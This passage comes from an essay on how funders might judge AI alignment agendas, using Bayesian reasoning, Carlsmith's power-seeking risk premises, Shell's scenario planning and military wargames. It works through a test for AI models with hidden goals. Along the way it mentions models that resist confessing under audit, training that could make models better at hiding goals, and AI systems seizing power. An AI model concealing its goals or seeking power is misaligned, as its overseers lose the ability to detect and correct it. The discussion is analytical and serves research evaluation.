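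Failure stories about whole agendas also go out of date, because agendas change and a fixed algorithm doesn't. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* explains why Matolcsi became sceptical of ARC's plans after a little over a year as a theoretical researcher there. ARC's later update describes an agenda that has developed so much over about 15 months that much of its current core appears in neither Matolcsi's critique nor ARC's own earlier overview. Even if Matolcsi was right about every obstacle, a funder would still have to ask which of them apply to the new version.

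### What a convincing success story is worth

Suppose that 20% of proposed agendas are useful, and that a funder asks every team for a story of how its work would help. Teams with useful agendas can write a convincing one 95% of the time. Teams with useless agendas manage it 90% of the time, since they too are clever people who know what funders find convincing. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an agenda with a convincing story is useful:

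P(useful | story) = (0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.91 ≈ 21%

The funder has read a convincing account of how the agenda would help and should be one percentage point more optimistic. For a team that fails to produce a story, the result is:

P(useful | no story) = (0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.01 / 0.09 ≈ 11%

A missing story nearly halves the estimate, so asking for one is worthwhile as a low-effort screen. But only 9% of teams would fail it, and the funder would learn almost nothing about the rest.

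These inputs are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. Convincing stories probably aren't rare, though, since Neel Nanda could collect 19 arguments for interpretability alone. How much a pass should raise the estimate that an agenda is useful depends on the ratio between the pass rates of useful and useless agendas, and better writing can raise both rates without changing the ratio much. A stricter request might change it. The funder could ask who would use the result, by what date they would need it, and what finding would show that the agenda had failed. If 70% of useful agendas and 30% of useless ones passed, a pass would raise the estimate from 20% to 37%, but 30% of the useful agendas would now not pass.

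The calculation treats the existence of a story as the only evidence. But somebody may also have tested a step in the story. For example, *AuditBench* partly tested whether auditing tools work on models that resist confessing. Such a test can change the estimate much more, but that change comes from the experiment rather than the story. The same calculation applies to critics' failure stories. If critics can write a convincing one about nearly any agenda, useful or not, then one more shouldn't worry a funder much.

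### Multiplying the steps

Most theories of impact are chains, and a chain succeeds only if every step does. To get its probability, we multiply the probability of each step, given that all the earlier steps have happened:

P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

If each of the six steps for the hidden-goal test has a 90% chance, the whole chain has a 53% chance. At 80% each, the chain has a 26% chance. A plan can therefore be likely to fail even when an assessor finds every step likely. Many people don't notice this, and may even rate a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts, an error known as the conjunction fallacy.

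An agenda with more than one route to impact has a better chance of succeeding. If two independent routes each have a 26% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.262)² ≈ 46%. But real routes tend to share steps. Suppose government auditors might use the hidden-goal test even if the companies don't. Both routes still need the test to work, first on planted goals and then on goals that nobody planted. If they share those two steps and every step has an 80% chance, the chance that at least one route works is 42%.

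The error from treating routes as independent grows with the number of routes. If each of Nanda's 19 arguments has a 10% chance of coming true, and they are independent, the chance that at least one does is 86%. But if all 19 require researchers to understand what is happening inside a model, and there is a 30% chance that they will, the combined chance can't exceed 30%. An advocate can raise an estimate by listing more routes, just as a sceptic can lower it by listing more steps.

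### The dispute over the "multiple stage fallacy"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, thinks the sceptic's version is so likely to mislead that nobody should use it. His essay *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses the example of a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for an overall chance of about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

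Yudkowsky finds three errors in arguments that multiply the probabilities of successive stages. People fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had gone well. They overlook other possible ways to reach the outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so every added stage lowers the product, even a stage that was nearly certain to go well.

The error about learning is easy to make with the hidden-goal test. Consider two steps, in which a company runs the test and then holds back a model that fails it. Suppose half of all companies are careful and have a 90% chance of taking each step, while the other half are careless and have a 10% chance. The chance that a company takes both steps is 41%, because a company that has run the test is probably one of the careful ones and therefore likely to take the second step too. An assessor who multiplies the average chance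 of each step, 50%, gets only 25%.

Trump won the nomination. Silver wrote in his post-mortem, *How I Acted Like A Pundit And Screwed Up On Donald Trump* (2016), that 2% or 5% had been too low but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". If so, the six stages made the estimate five to seven times too low, which is a large error, but a more careful forecaster would still have expected Trump to lose.

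The best-known example in AI is an argument by Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), breaks the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some powerful skill, such as hacking or military strategy, and that also make plans and understand what power would let them do. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave off-the-cuff numbers of his own in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

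| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 95% |
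| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 69% |

Carlsmith anticipated much of the criticism. He warned in the report that people may fail to update on earlier premises and that extra premises may lower the answer. He also called the 5% a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. (In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.) Soares thought these caveats were insufficient. Somebody who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will give each premise about 50%, so the answer for n premises will be about 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between them.

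Soares then reversed the argument. Suppose that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be pretty easy, and AI researchers handle it competently. Modest-sounding probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions give a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares meant the example to show that the answer may depend on which outcome the assessor writes as a chain of required conditions. The probabilities weren't Soares's own estimates.

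Carlsmith's replies, printed alongside the criticism, question whether survival requires all three. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, so 22.5% is too low for the same reason that a catastrophe estimate can be. The replies also insist that some claims do depend on every step. To estimate the chance that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities. When one factor drives several premises, the remedy is to make it a separate premise.

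The estimates give Soares's objection some support. He estimated 69% using six premises and 77% using a shorter version with three, and he suspected that even 77% was too low. The superforecasters' probabilities for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but they gave 1% when asked directly for the chance that all six were true. These figures are medians, and the product of medians needn't equal the median of the products, so part of that gap may have nothing to do with bias. Carlsmith got about 5% from both versions, but he had deliberately kept them consistent, so the match isn't independent evidence.

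But the number of premises can't explain most of the disagreement. On the same three-premise version, Carlsmith estimated about 5% and Soares 77%. Soares took this as a sign that they disagreed about AI. For example, he expected that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would usually be able to kill everyone, which leaves few chances to learn from a smaller disaster.

Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the odds that cryonics will work was Yudkowsky's other example, defends multiplying the probabilities of a plan's steps in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had used conditional probabilities and saw no other route to success worth including, though an early version of his estimate put too much weight on failure for "other reasons". He argues that writing out the steps counters the tendency to underestimate how much can go wrong with a plan, and that businesses routinely use the method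 to estimate how many website visitors will buy something. He thinks two bad examples can't show that the method usually fails. A reader of Yudkowsky's post quoted a comment on Kaufman's Facebook page from a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters used the method constantly.

Kaufman is right that the method is sound, but the website is an easy case. The business can count how many of last month's visitors put something in their basket and how many of those went on to pay, so its conditional probabilities come from data. No such data exist for most steps in an alignment agenda's theory of impact. Carlsmith's result ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high guesses for the premises, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood.

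Writing out the steps still helps assessors find the weakest one. Multiplying the steps' probabilities together is much less useful for comparing agendas, because the result depends on how many steps each team divides its plan into. If assessors give every step 80%, a plan written as three steps gets 51%, while the same plan written as twelve steps gets 7%.

### What the story leaves out

A scenario in which an agenda succeeds may not describe what would have happened without it, so even a correct probability of success doesn't measure the agenda's counterfactual impact. Suppose the chain for the hidden-goal test has a 26% chance of success, but in 70% of the futures where it succeeds, another group would have had a similar test ready in time. The agenda then makes the difference in only about 8% of futures.

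Some funders' criteria address part of this. In *AI alignment topics*, a funding notice, Christiano expects to support topics outside the usual research paradigms or researchers with unusual backgrounds, without ruling out traditional projects. Unconventional work is probably less likely to happen without the money. Christiano also asks for work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general. This matters because the same research can both help and do harm. For example, a method for reading a model's goals might help a company fix a dangerous system, but it might also help build a more capable one sooner.

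Teams applying for grants have little reason to write a scenario in which their work does harm, so an assessor has to ask for one. The hidden-goal test, for example, could give false reassurance. It might also lead a company to train its models until they pass, which could make them better at hiding their goals. If such effects caused a catastrophe in 3% of futures, the net benefit would fall from eight percentage points to about five, less than a fifth of the 26% in the success story.

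## Did scenario planning help companies and public bodies?

Scenario planning means testing an organisation's plans against a small set of scenarios. Companies and governments were using it long before anyone applied it to AI. Its best-known success is at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. In October 1973 Arab oil exporters cut production and imposed an embargo, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. Shell's planners had spent the previous two years warning managers that something like this could happen.

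### What Shell's planners did before the oil shock

From 1965 Shell used a computerised system to plan six years ahead, on the assumption that business would continue much as before. Long-range studies in the late 1960s suggested that it wouldn't, because world demand for oil was growing faster than exporters would want to raise production. Pierre Wack joined the London planning department from Shell's French company in 1971 and developed scenarios there with his colleague Ted Newland, work he describes in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985).

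By his account, the four scenarios of 1971 failed. They covered continued growth, much higher taxes imposed by the exporting countries, a weak world economy, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. Shell's directors could not use them. The scenarios listed possible events but gave managers no basis for judging them.

The planners then studied what each exporting country wanted. Saudi Arabia had huge reserves but limited use for more money, and during inflation its oil would hold its value better in the ground than cash would in a bank. Indonesia could have spent more money but didn't have enough oil to earn it. No exporter had both ample reserves and ample use for the income, so the planners doubted that anyone would pump enough to meet the forecast demand.

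In September 1972, Shell's planners presented six scenarios in two families. In one family, oil ran short around 1975, when an important price agreement with the exporters was due for renegotiation. In the other, there was enough oil, and the planners included it mainly to show how much would have to go right. One scenario needed three "miracles": large discoveries in every oil region, exporters willing to drain their reserves for consumers' benefit, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance of the necessary discoveries. If there were only three regions and their chances were independent, the chance of success in all of them would be 2.7%.

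This got the directors' attention, but Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres acted on it. In 1973 the planners tried again and told managers that a disruption was certain and that only its timing and size were in doubt. The embargo began that October, about two years earlier than they had expected.

### How much did the scenarios help Shell?

Wack claimed that the scenarios changed how managers saw the world. They prepared Shell for slower growth and encouraged it to give its national companies more freedom, which helped it adapt faster. He admitted that the embargo convinced any managers who still had doubts, which makes it hard to tell how much effect the scenarios had.

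Later versions of the story make larger claims. Shell (2013) credited the 1973 scenarios with financial gains "running into the billions of dollars", from selling refineries and other installations or not replacing them. The magazine strategy+business wrote that scenario planning alerted Shell's directors in advance to the 1973 crisis, the price shock of 1979 and the collapse of the oil market in 1986.

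Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974 and worked on the scenario team, remembers the team's work differently. Jefferson (2022) writes in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* that the highest oil price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel. A year later the official price of Gulf oil was above $11. He also writes that Wack and Newland were incurable optimists who took too little notice of the risks that led to the 1979 shock, and prepared too late for the fall in prices that followed. In 1976 Jefferson had a hunch that the Shah of Iran would be overthrown, but only one colleague on the team supported it.

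The accounts even disagree about dates. Wack calls the 1973 scenarios "the Rapids", but Jefferson says the term first appeared in a scenario book of October 1974, a year after the embargo. The historian Jenny Andersson, who used the company's scenario archive for *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), says the planners began work on the Rapids in 1971. This disagreement doesn't affect the basic warning, because Jefferson confirms that the January 1973 scenarios included sudden changes in the price and supply of oil before 1980, and that a report in May 1973 warned of a threat to the industrialised world.

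Jefferson also has a reputation at stake, and he recalls privately guessing $10–12 a barrel. But Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) reached a similar conclusion in *Living in the Futures*, a less personal history for which they interviewed almost every surviving veteran of Shell's scenario work. They had both worked at Shell themselves, one of them on the scenario team, so they had little reason to belittle that work. They found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies. They think that scenarios about a particular project or country helped Shell make better decisions, but that the famous global scenarios helped "only indirectly".

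The larger claims for Shell's scenarios are difficult to support when Shell is compared with its rivals. Andersson describes a BP study that also foresaw exporters restricting supply, and reports that oil companies in general made spectacular profits after 1973. We therefore can't judge the value of the scenarios from Shell's profits. We would need a list of decisions that Shell made because of its scenarios and that its rivals did not make.

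The historian Bretton Fosbrook has questioned whether scenarios affected Shell's strategy at all. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, replies that Wack's papers show they did. In one of the clearest examples, a 1971 scenario in which nuclear power and coal took a larger share of the market contributed to a bad decision, Shell's purchase of half of a nuclear reactor business in 1973. Shell gave up its share in 1981, after concluding that it couldn't build the reactor profitably. On the positive side, Jefferson used a scenario called "Hard Times" to talk Shell's refining planners out of an expansion in 1981, and says that the scenario team's main influence was to curb unjustified enthusiasm for heavy investment.

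So the scenarios changed some of Shell's decisions, for better and for worse, and nobody has shown what they added up to.

### The two-axis method

Many people now associate Shell with a simpler procedure. A group lists the uncertainties that matter to its decision and picks the two that seem most important and hardest to predict. Each becomes an axis with two extremes. The group writes a story for each of the four combinations, then checks which of its plans would work in all four.

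Wack had tried a two-axis grid in France in about 1970. One axis was whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and the other was whether the French government would keep or liberalise its restrictive oil policy. He concluded that combining obvious uncertainties "did not help much with decision making". According to Wilkinson and Kupers, such grids were never central at Shell. Peter Schwartz, who ran the scenario team in the early 1980s, later promoted them at the consultancy Global Business Network. Shell's own process was still influential elsewhere, and Wilkinson and Kupers cite a US government report's estimate that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed used or adapted it.

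The two-axis method is quick and gives a group four futures that its members can remember, but it varies only two uncertainties. If six yes-or-no uncertainties matter, there are 64 possible combinations, and each of the four futures has to represent 16 of them. Suppose a funder chooses the difficulty of alignment and the time until transformative AI as the axes. Whoever writes the stories then decides whether companies would run a test for hidden goals, although the value of the test may depend more on that than on either axis.

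Wack's remedy was to look for what he called predetermined elements, the consequences of events that have already happened. If heavy rain falls on the upper Ganges, the towns downstream will flood within days, so planners don't need a scenario without a flood. Shell tried to find similar facts about oil by studying the exporters. This work persuaded the directors in 1972, but it took much more research than a two-axis workshop does.

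### Do companies that plan this way perform better?

Comparing many companies could avoid some of the problems with the Shell story. *Does Scenario Planning Affect Performance?* (Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis, 2001) reports two exploratory studies of British firms, one of water companies and one of IT consultancies. The studies found some signs that firms using scenarios had better financial results.

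This doesn't show that the scenarios produced the results. A profitable company can afford a planning department, so success may have led to the scenarios (reverse causation). The studies missed companies that used scenarios and then went bankrupt (survivorship bias). They also relied on firms to report whether they used scenarios, and a manager might count a single afternoon's workshop. Britain has only a few dozen water companies, so that comparison also had to be small.

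Rohrbeck and Kum used a better design in *Corporate Foresight and Its Impact on Firm Performance* (2018). In 2008 they assessed how much foresight 83 large European companies needed, given their business environment, and how well developed their foresight methods were. In 2015, the companies whose methods had matched their needs were 33% more profitable than the average, and their market value had grown 200% more.

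Because of the seven-year gap, good results in 2015 can't have caused planning in 2008, but good management could have caused both. Suppose that half of all companies are well managed and earn a 12% return, while the rest earn 8%. If 80% of the well-managed companies practise foresight and only 20% of the others do, the companies that practise it will earn 11.2% on average and those that don't will earn 8.8%. The first group's return is 27% higher, even though foresight has no effect in this example.

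Survivorship is still a problem, because a company that collapsed or was bought before 2015 has no results for that year. The profit figures come from company accounts, but the assessment of foresight depends largely on what managers said about their own firms. Foresight also covers much more than scenarios, including routine monitoring of new technologies, so even if the effect is real, scenario planning might have contributed little to it.

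Much of the other evidence is what managers believe. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a survey of 77 large companies which concluded that foresight improves a company's ability to notice change, respond to it and learn. Managers who have spent months on an exercise may believe this even if it made no difference. Field experiments, such as those by Phadnis and colleagues, avoid some of these problems, but they measure managers' judgments rather than company profits.

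It is also unclear what these studies are averaging. Crawford's *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology* suggests there are arguably as many methods as practitioners. Some organisations also hardly use the results. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Wade and colleagues of climate scenarios at 24 major Australian companies. Many of the companies treated the scenarios as a box-ticking exercise, and only some could point to concrete changes in their investments, business models or handling of risk. A survey that counted all 24 as users of scenario planning would probably underestimate what a serious exercise can do.

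### Do the effects last?

Public bodies and communities have no profits to compare, so researchers look for lasting effects instead. Oteros-Rozas and colleagues re-examined 23 projects from 2003 to 2014 that had involved local people in building scenarios. Only two showed evidence of effects more than a year after the projects ended, according to Cairns and Wright in *Making scenario interventions matter*.

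Two out of 23 is a poor record, but some of the other 21 may have had effects that nobody looked for. The review came out in 2015, so the latest projects had had barely a year to show results. Other biases probably make the method look more effective than it is. A workshop that achieved nothing is less likely to be written up and so to enter a review, and organisers who report on their own projects have a reason to see results. Where a project seems to have had a lasting effect, the community may have kept using its scenarios because it was already determined to act. Cairns and Wright find only limited confirmation that scenarios have lasting benefits, and say that a proper answer would require reviewing a broad sample of projects at least a decade later.

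*Backcasting for a sustainable future* (Quist, 2007) comes closer to that. Quist followed up three Dutch projects, on new protein foods, household nutrition and rural land use, after five to ten years. Each had begun with a desirable future and worked back to the steps needed to reach it. Quist writes that backcasting projects vary considerably in how much they lead to over such a period. That makes it hard to defend a blanket claim that backcasting works or doesn't work.

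Quist relied heavily on interviews with participants, and had previously worked on meat alternatives and run a backcasting project on household nutrition himself. That gave him access and detailed knowledge, but also a stake in the answer. Reverse causation is a particular worry. If food companies were already interested in plant proteins, that interest could explain both why they joined a project on the subject and why they carried on afterwards. The interviews are also prone to survivorship bias, since people still working in a field are easier to find and more likely to trace their work back to a workshop. Follow-up activity doesn't establish benefit either, because a project can lead to ten more research projects without changing what anyone eats.

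A case at NASA shows how slowly an effect might appear and how hard it would be to prove. Chermack and colleagues summarise González and Heracleous's study of the Johnson Space Center, which oversees human spaceflight. In 2005 the centre's new director asked for a 20-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership produced three scenarios that took commercial and foreign space programmes seriously. The centre's leaders rejected them at a retreat in 2006, partly because many thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. Over the following years the centre nevertheless formed partnerships with industry and adopted an idea from one of the scenarios, that it should coordinate the work of others.

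The scenarios may have prepared people for that change. But SpaceX was flying NASA astronauts by 2020, and the centre would have had to work with companies by then even without the scenarios. One member of the research team had worked inside NASA for more than 30 years, which again adds detail to the study but is also its main weakness.

### Checking old energy scenarios

The accuracy of old scenarios is easier to check than their effect on decisions. Jefferson's history quotes enough dated figures from Shell's scenario books to compare some of them with events:

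| Published | What the scenario book contained | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 1973 | An oil price of $6.15 a barrel in the highest scenario | Above $11 a year later |
| January 1976 | Nuclear power providing nearly 50% of electricity by 1990 | About 17% worldwide |
| January 1977 | No major impact from solar panels before the first decades of the 21st century | Correct |
| 1992 | In one of two scenarios, solar and other renewable power cheaper than fossil fuels in many places by 2020 | Broadly correct |

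One test of the scenarios is whether they covered what happened. In 1973 they didn't, because the actual oil price was far above the highest price in the scenarios. Conventional forecasts could do just as badly. Wack gives the example of a major oil company's 1978 forecast of oil demand. By 1984, actual demand was well outside the forecast range.

The successes are harder to interpret. In 1998 Shell published one scenario in which the Kyoto climate agreement worked and another in which the European Union ratified it but the United States didn't. The second happened, but a set of scenarios that covers most of the likely outcomes will almost always include the right one. The 1976 book likewise had a "nuclear disappointment" case alongside its optimistic figure. Without probabilities, we can't tell whether Shell's planners were well calibrated. Jefferson also chose which figures to quote, so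 the four in the table aren't a fair sample for calculating a success rate.

Some scenarios are also conditional, so a number that turns out wrong isn't necessarily a mistake. In a 1994 World Energy Council report that Jefferson co-edited, renewable sources met 29.6% of the world's energy demand in 2020 under an "Ecologically Driven" scenario. The actual share was well below that, but the world also didn't adopt the policies the scenario assumed. The same applies to a scenario in which an alignment agenda succeeds because every leading company cooperates. If they don't cooperate, the scenario can't be used to judge whether the agenda would have worked.

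An inaccurate scenario can still be useful. Shell built a large energy model for its 2007 scenarios, and Wilkinson and Kupers name three major events that soon followed and did not fit it: the 2008 financial crisis, the American shale gas boom and Germany's faster move to renewable energy after the Fukushima disaster. But the planners had also used the model to trace the effects of a deep recession, so they could give Shell's executives scenarios for a recession and recovery within days of the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers.

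### How far does this carry over to alignment?

Shell mostly used scenarios to choose among its own options. When Jefferson argued against expanding the refineries, the decision was Shell's to make, and within a few years the oil market showed whether it had been wise. Shell's planners also had many chances to learn which kinds of scenarios managers ignored. Wilkinson and Kupers count 34 rounds of global and long-term energy scenarios and updates between 1971 and 2013.

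A funder of alignment research has some of these advantages. It can spread its money over several agendas, and it can stop paying for one whose early experiments fail, much as Shell left the nuclear business. But there will be only one transition to advanced AI, and other people will make most of the important decisions.

The closest parallel at Shell is its attempt to get governments to act. In 1973 Wack's team warned the major oil-consuming countries about the coming shortage, and correctly concluded from these talks that governments would respond only after it happened. Turnbull finds from British archives that Shell's scenarios influenced the government's thinking about saving energy, partly through former and seconded oil company staff, but that the proposed policies caused a good deal of confusion. Shell had an interest in the policies it recommended, because it hoped they would discourage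 governments from nationalising oil. AI companies and researchers who use scenarios to brief governments also have interests of their own.

If the scenarios' record with governments is a guide, a funder should be most doubtful about the steps that require others to respond to a warning. For the hidden-goal test, those steps are running the test and holding back a model that fails it. Wack's team made progress on oil by asking what Saudi Arabia would do with the extra money. A funder could similarly ask what a company would gain by delaying a product over a warning it isn't sure is correct.

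## How reliable are wargames and tabletop exercises?

In a wargame, players decide what each party does, so they can do things that the writer of a scenario never considered. *Defense Analysis* (2023), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a wargame as a simulated conflict whose players make choices and then deal with the consequences. A tabletop exercise is usually shorter, with more discussion and fewer rules. Either could help assess the steps in a theory of impact that depend on someone responding to a warning. For example, a funder who wonders whether the hidden-goal test would lead a company to delay a product could ask experienced managers to play the company and see what they do.

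### How a game produces a result

The organisers write an opening situation and give each player a role, such as a president, a company or an enemy fleet. On each turn, the players choose their moves. An umpire, also called a facilitator or game master, then rules on what happens, and the result becomes the starting point for the next turn. Some umpires follow a detailed rulebook and roll dice, others rely on their own judgment, and many do both.

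The players can decide whether to run the hidden-goal test, but the umpire decides whether it works. Suppose that dice give the AI a dangerous hidden goal in 60% of games, and that every such AI causes a catastrophe unless the test catches it. The players always run the test and always hold back a model that fails. If the umpire lets the test catch 80% of the dangerous AIs, catastrophes fall from 60% of games to 12%. If another umpire lets it catch 20%, they fall only to 48%. The test looks four times as valuable under the first umpire, although the players behaved identically and the games gave no evidence of how well the test works.

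A game can provide evidence about what people would decide, but the technical steps of a theory of impact are mostly assumptions the organisers put in.

### Four military games

Armed forces have the longest record of using wargames. Four well-known cases differ in whether the game's result matched later events, whether leaders acted on it, and whether the organisers allowed a result they disliked.

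| Game | Did it match events? | Did leaders act on it? | Could it produce an unwelcome result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Naval War College, 1919–41 | Largely, with costly gaps | Yes, over many years | Yes |
| Japanese game for Midway, 1942 | Right about the danger, wrong about its source | Hardly | No |
| Sigma games on Vietnam, 1964 | Broadly | No | Yes |
| Millennium Challenge, 2002 | Unknown | Disputed | Only at first |

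Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College played well over a hundred wargames against Japan. In many of the early games, the American fleet rushed across the Pacific and arrived too weak to win. This helped persuade officers that the fleet would have to advance in stages and capture bases on the way, which is roughly what the Navy later did. Chester Nimitz, a former student who commanded the Pacific Fleet in World War II, said afterwards that only the kamikaze attacks had come as a surprise.

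Nimitz's remark gave the games too much credit. The umpires could only give Japanese weapons the abilities that the US Navy knew about, and the Navy badly underestimated Japan's newest torpedo. In August 1942, Japanese cruisers sank four Allied heavy cruisers in a night battle off Savo Island. Most events of a war will also appear in at least one of more than a hundred games played in different ways, just as one of Shell's two scenarios for the Kyoto agreement was likely to be right. The change of plan, which came from officers losing repeatedly, is better evidence for the games than Nimitz's remark.

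In May 1942, a month before Japan lost four carriers at Midway, Japanese officers rehearsed the attack aboard the battleship *Yamato*. Masatake Okumiya, one of the umpires, rolled dice for an attack by American land-based bombers and got nine hits, enough to sink two carriers. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was presiding, cut the hits to three, so only one carrier sank. That carrier then reappeared in the next stage of the game.

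The story comes from a book by Okumiya and Mitsuo Fuchida, and historians have found Fuchida unreliable on other parts of the battle. Even if the story is accurate, Ugaki's ruling was closer than the dice roll to what happened in the real battle, where bombers based on Midway didn't hit a single carrier and dive-bombers from American carriers did the damage. The worse mistake was to overrule the dice without following up on what would happen if the carriers came under attack while their own aircraft were away. Ugaki also asked about this during the game, and got a vague answer.

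The Pentagon's Sigma games of 1964 tested American policy in Vietnam. In the second game that year, bombing stiffened North Vietnam's resistance, which, according to H. R. McMaster's history *Dereliction of Duty*, undercut the assumption that gradually heavier bombing could bring victory. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, took part but still recommended sustained bombing in February 1965. The campaign went on until 1968 without breaking the North's will to fight. But American officials had played the North Vietnamese leaders, and umpires had ruled on what the bombs achieved, so a supporter of bombing could reasonably have replied in 1964 that the game only reflected its organisers' opinions.

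Millennium Challenge 2002 was far larger, involving about 13,500 participants and costing some $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, commanded the opposing side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic eavesdropping, then attacked with missiles and small boats and sank 16 American ships. The organisers refloated the fleet and restricted what his side could do, and Van Riper gave up his command in protest.

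The organisers had some good reasons to restart. Thousands of troops were waiting to carry out live exercises, and the simulation had placed the fleet unrealistically close to shore. But because of the restrictions that followed, an American win couldn't show that the new methods under test worked, and the military command conceded in its own report that the restrictions had in effect scripted the ending. Nobody knows whether Van Riper's opening attack would have succeeded in a real war, because no similar war followed.

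These cases are famous because something dramatic happened during the game or after it, so we can't use them to estimate how often wargames are right. That would require comparing a large sample of ordinary games with later events. Few wars allow such a comparison, and the records are hard to get. GAO found in 2023 that the US Defense Department stored information about its wargames in systems that didn't share data with others.

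### What a game can establish

*The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) argues that games can produce knowledge good enough to use in planning, but also "valid-looking garbage". Rubel, then chairman of the Naval War College's wargaming department, thought certain principles could help people tell the two apart. He also thought gaming would have to become a profession before its results reliably deserved the confidence people already had in them. In 2023, the US Government Accountability Office found that none of the five US military services had set standard education or qualifications for wargamers.

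Others in the field have similar doubts. According to an article on the defence website War on the Rocks, written about five years after Pentagon leaders began a push to revive wargaming in 2015, practitioners still didn't know whether the department's games were working. *The DOD Needs a Joint Wargaming Center* (2022), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that runs wargames itself, says that many games lead to reports based on bad data and shaped by personal and institutional bias. Becca Wasser, who headed the CNAS gaming lab, told the journalist Chris Gordon that players can come away from the same game with different lessons, and that results always need to be paired with other research (*Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*). People who want more money and training for wargaming have a reason to say that standards are low, though saying so could also hurt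 the reputation of their own work.

A single game is good at showing that a plan has a gap. Van Riper needed only one attack to raise doubt about the fleet's defences, much as Paul Christiano needs only one plausible failure story to reject a training method. The fleet's position near the shore showed that somebody still has to check whether the gap is in the plan or in the simulation.

Claims about what usually happens need many games. A piece published by CIMSEC, a maritime security forum, suggests that running several games under the same rules might reveal how different factors relate to one another, though large military games are hard to repeat. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a more experimental design, a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China in which 214 participants from academic, military, intelligence and government backgrounds played in 48 teams. Each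 team had a new AI-enabled weapon, and the researchers randomly varied how accurate the AI was and how well the crew had trained, so a difference between the groups' decisions would be evidence that these features had caused it.

But even 48 teams is a small sample for this purpose. If they were split evenly between accurate and inaccurate AI, each group would have 24 teams. If about half the teams chose to escalate, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 28 percentage points either way, so only a very large effect would be distinguishable from chance.

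Testing an alignment agenda would take even more games, because a funder would care about much smaller effects. Suppose players avoid catastrophe in 50% of games without the hidden-goal test and 60% with it. The organisers would need nearly 400 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The AI exercise with the best-documented series of games took almost four years to reach 43 games, and at that rate this experiment would take about 70 years.

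### Can role-playing predict what people will do?

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, has tested whether role-players can predict real decisions. Participants read a disguised description of an actual conflict, played the people involved, and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time. In one conflict, artists had occupied a museum to demand financial support from their government. Green matched the role-players' result to one of a short list of possible outcomes and compared it with what had happened. Other people read the same descriptions and predicted the outcome without role-playing.

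In the first large comparison, published in 2002, role-players were right 64% of the time. Game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, were right 37% of the time, and students using unaided judgment 28%. Green and J. Scott Armstrong later tested other ways of predicting the same kinds of conflict:

| Method | Conflicts | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing with interaction (2002) | 6 | 64% |
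| Game theorists (2002) | 6 | 37% |
| Unaided judgment of students (2002) | 6 | 28% |
| Unaided judgment of experts (2007) | 8 | 32% |
| Naval postgraduate students asked to think about each side's role (2011) | 9 | 31% |
| Role-playing with interaction (2011) | 9 | 60% |

The experts did barely better than chance, since guessing would have been right about 28% of the time. In the 2011 study, people who were told to think about how each side saw the situation did about half as well as groups who played the sides against each other. This is especially relevant to written scenarios, because an assessor working alone who imagines how an AI company would respond to an alarming test is doing something close to the less successful method.

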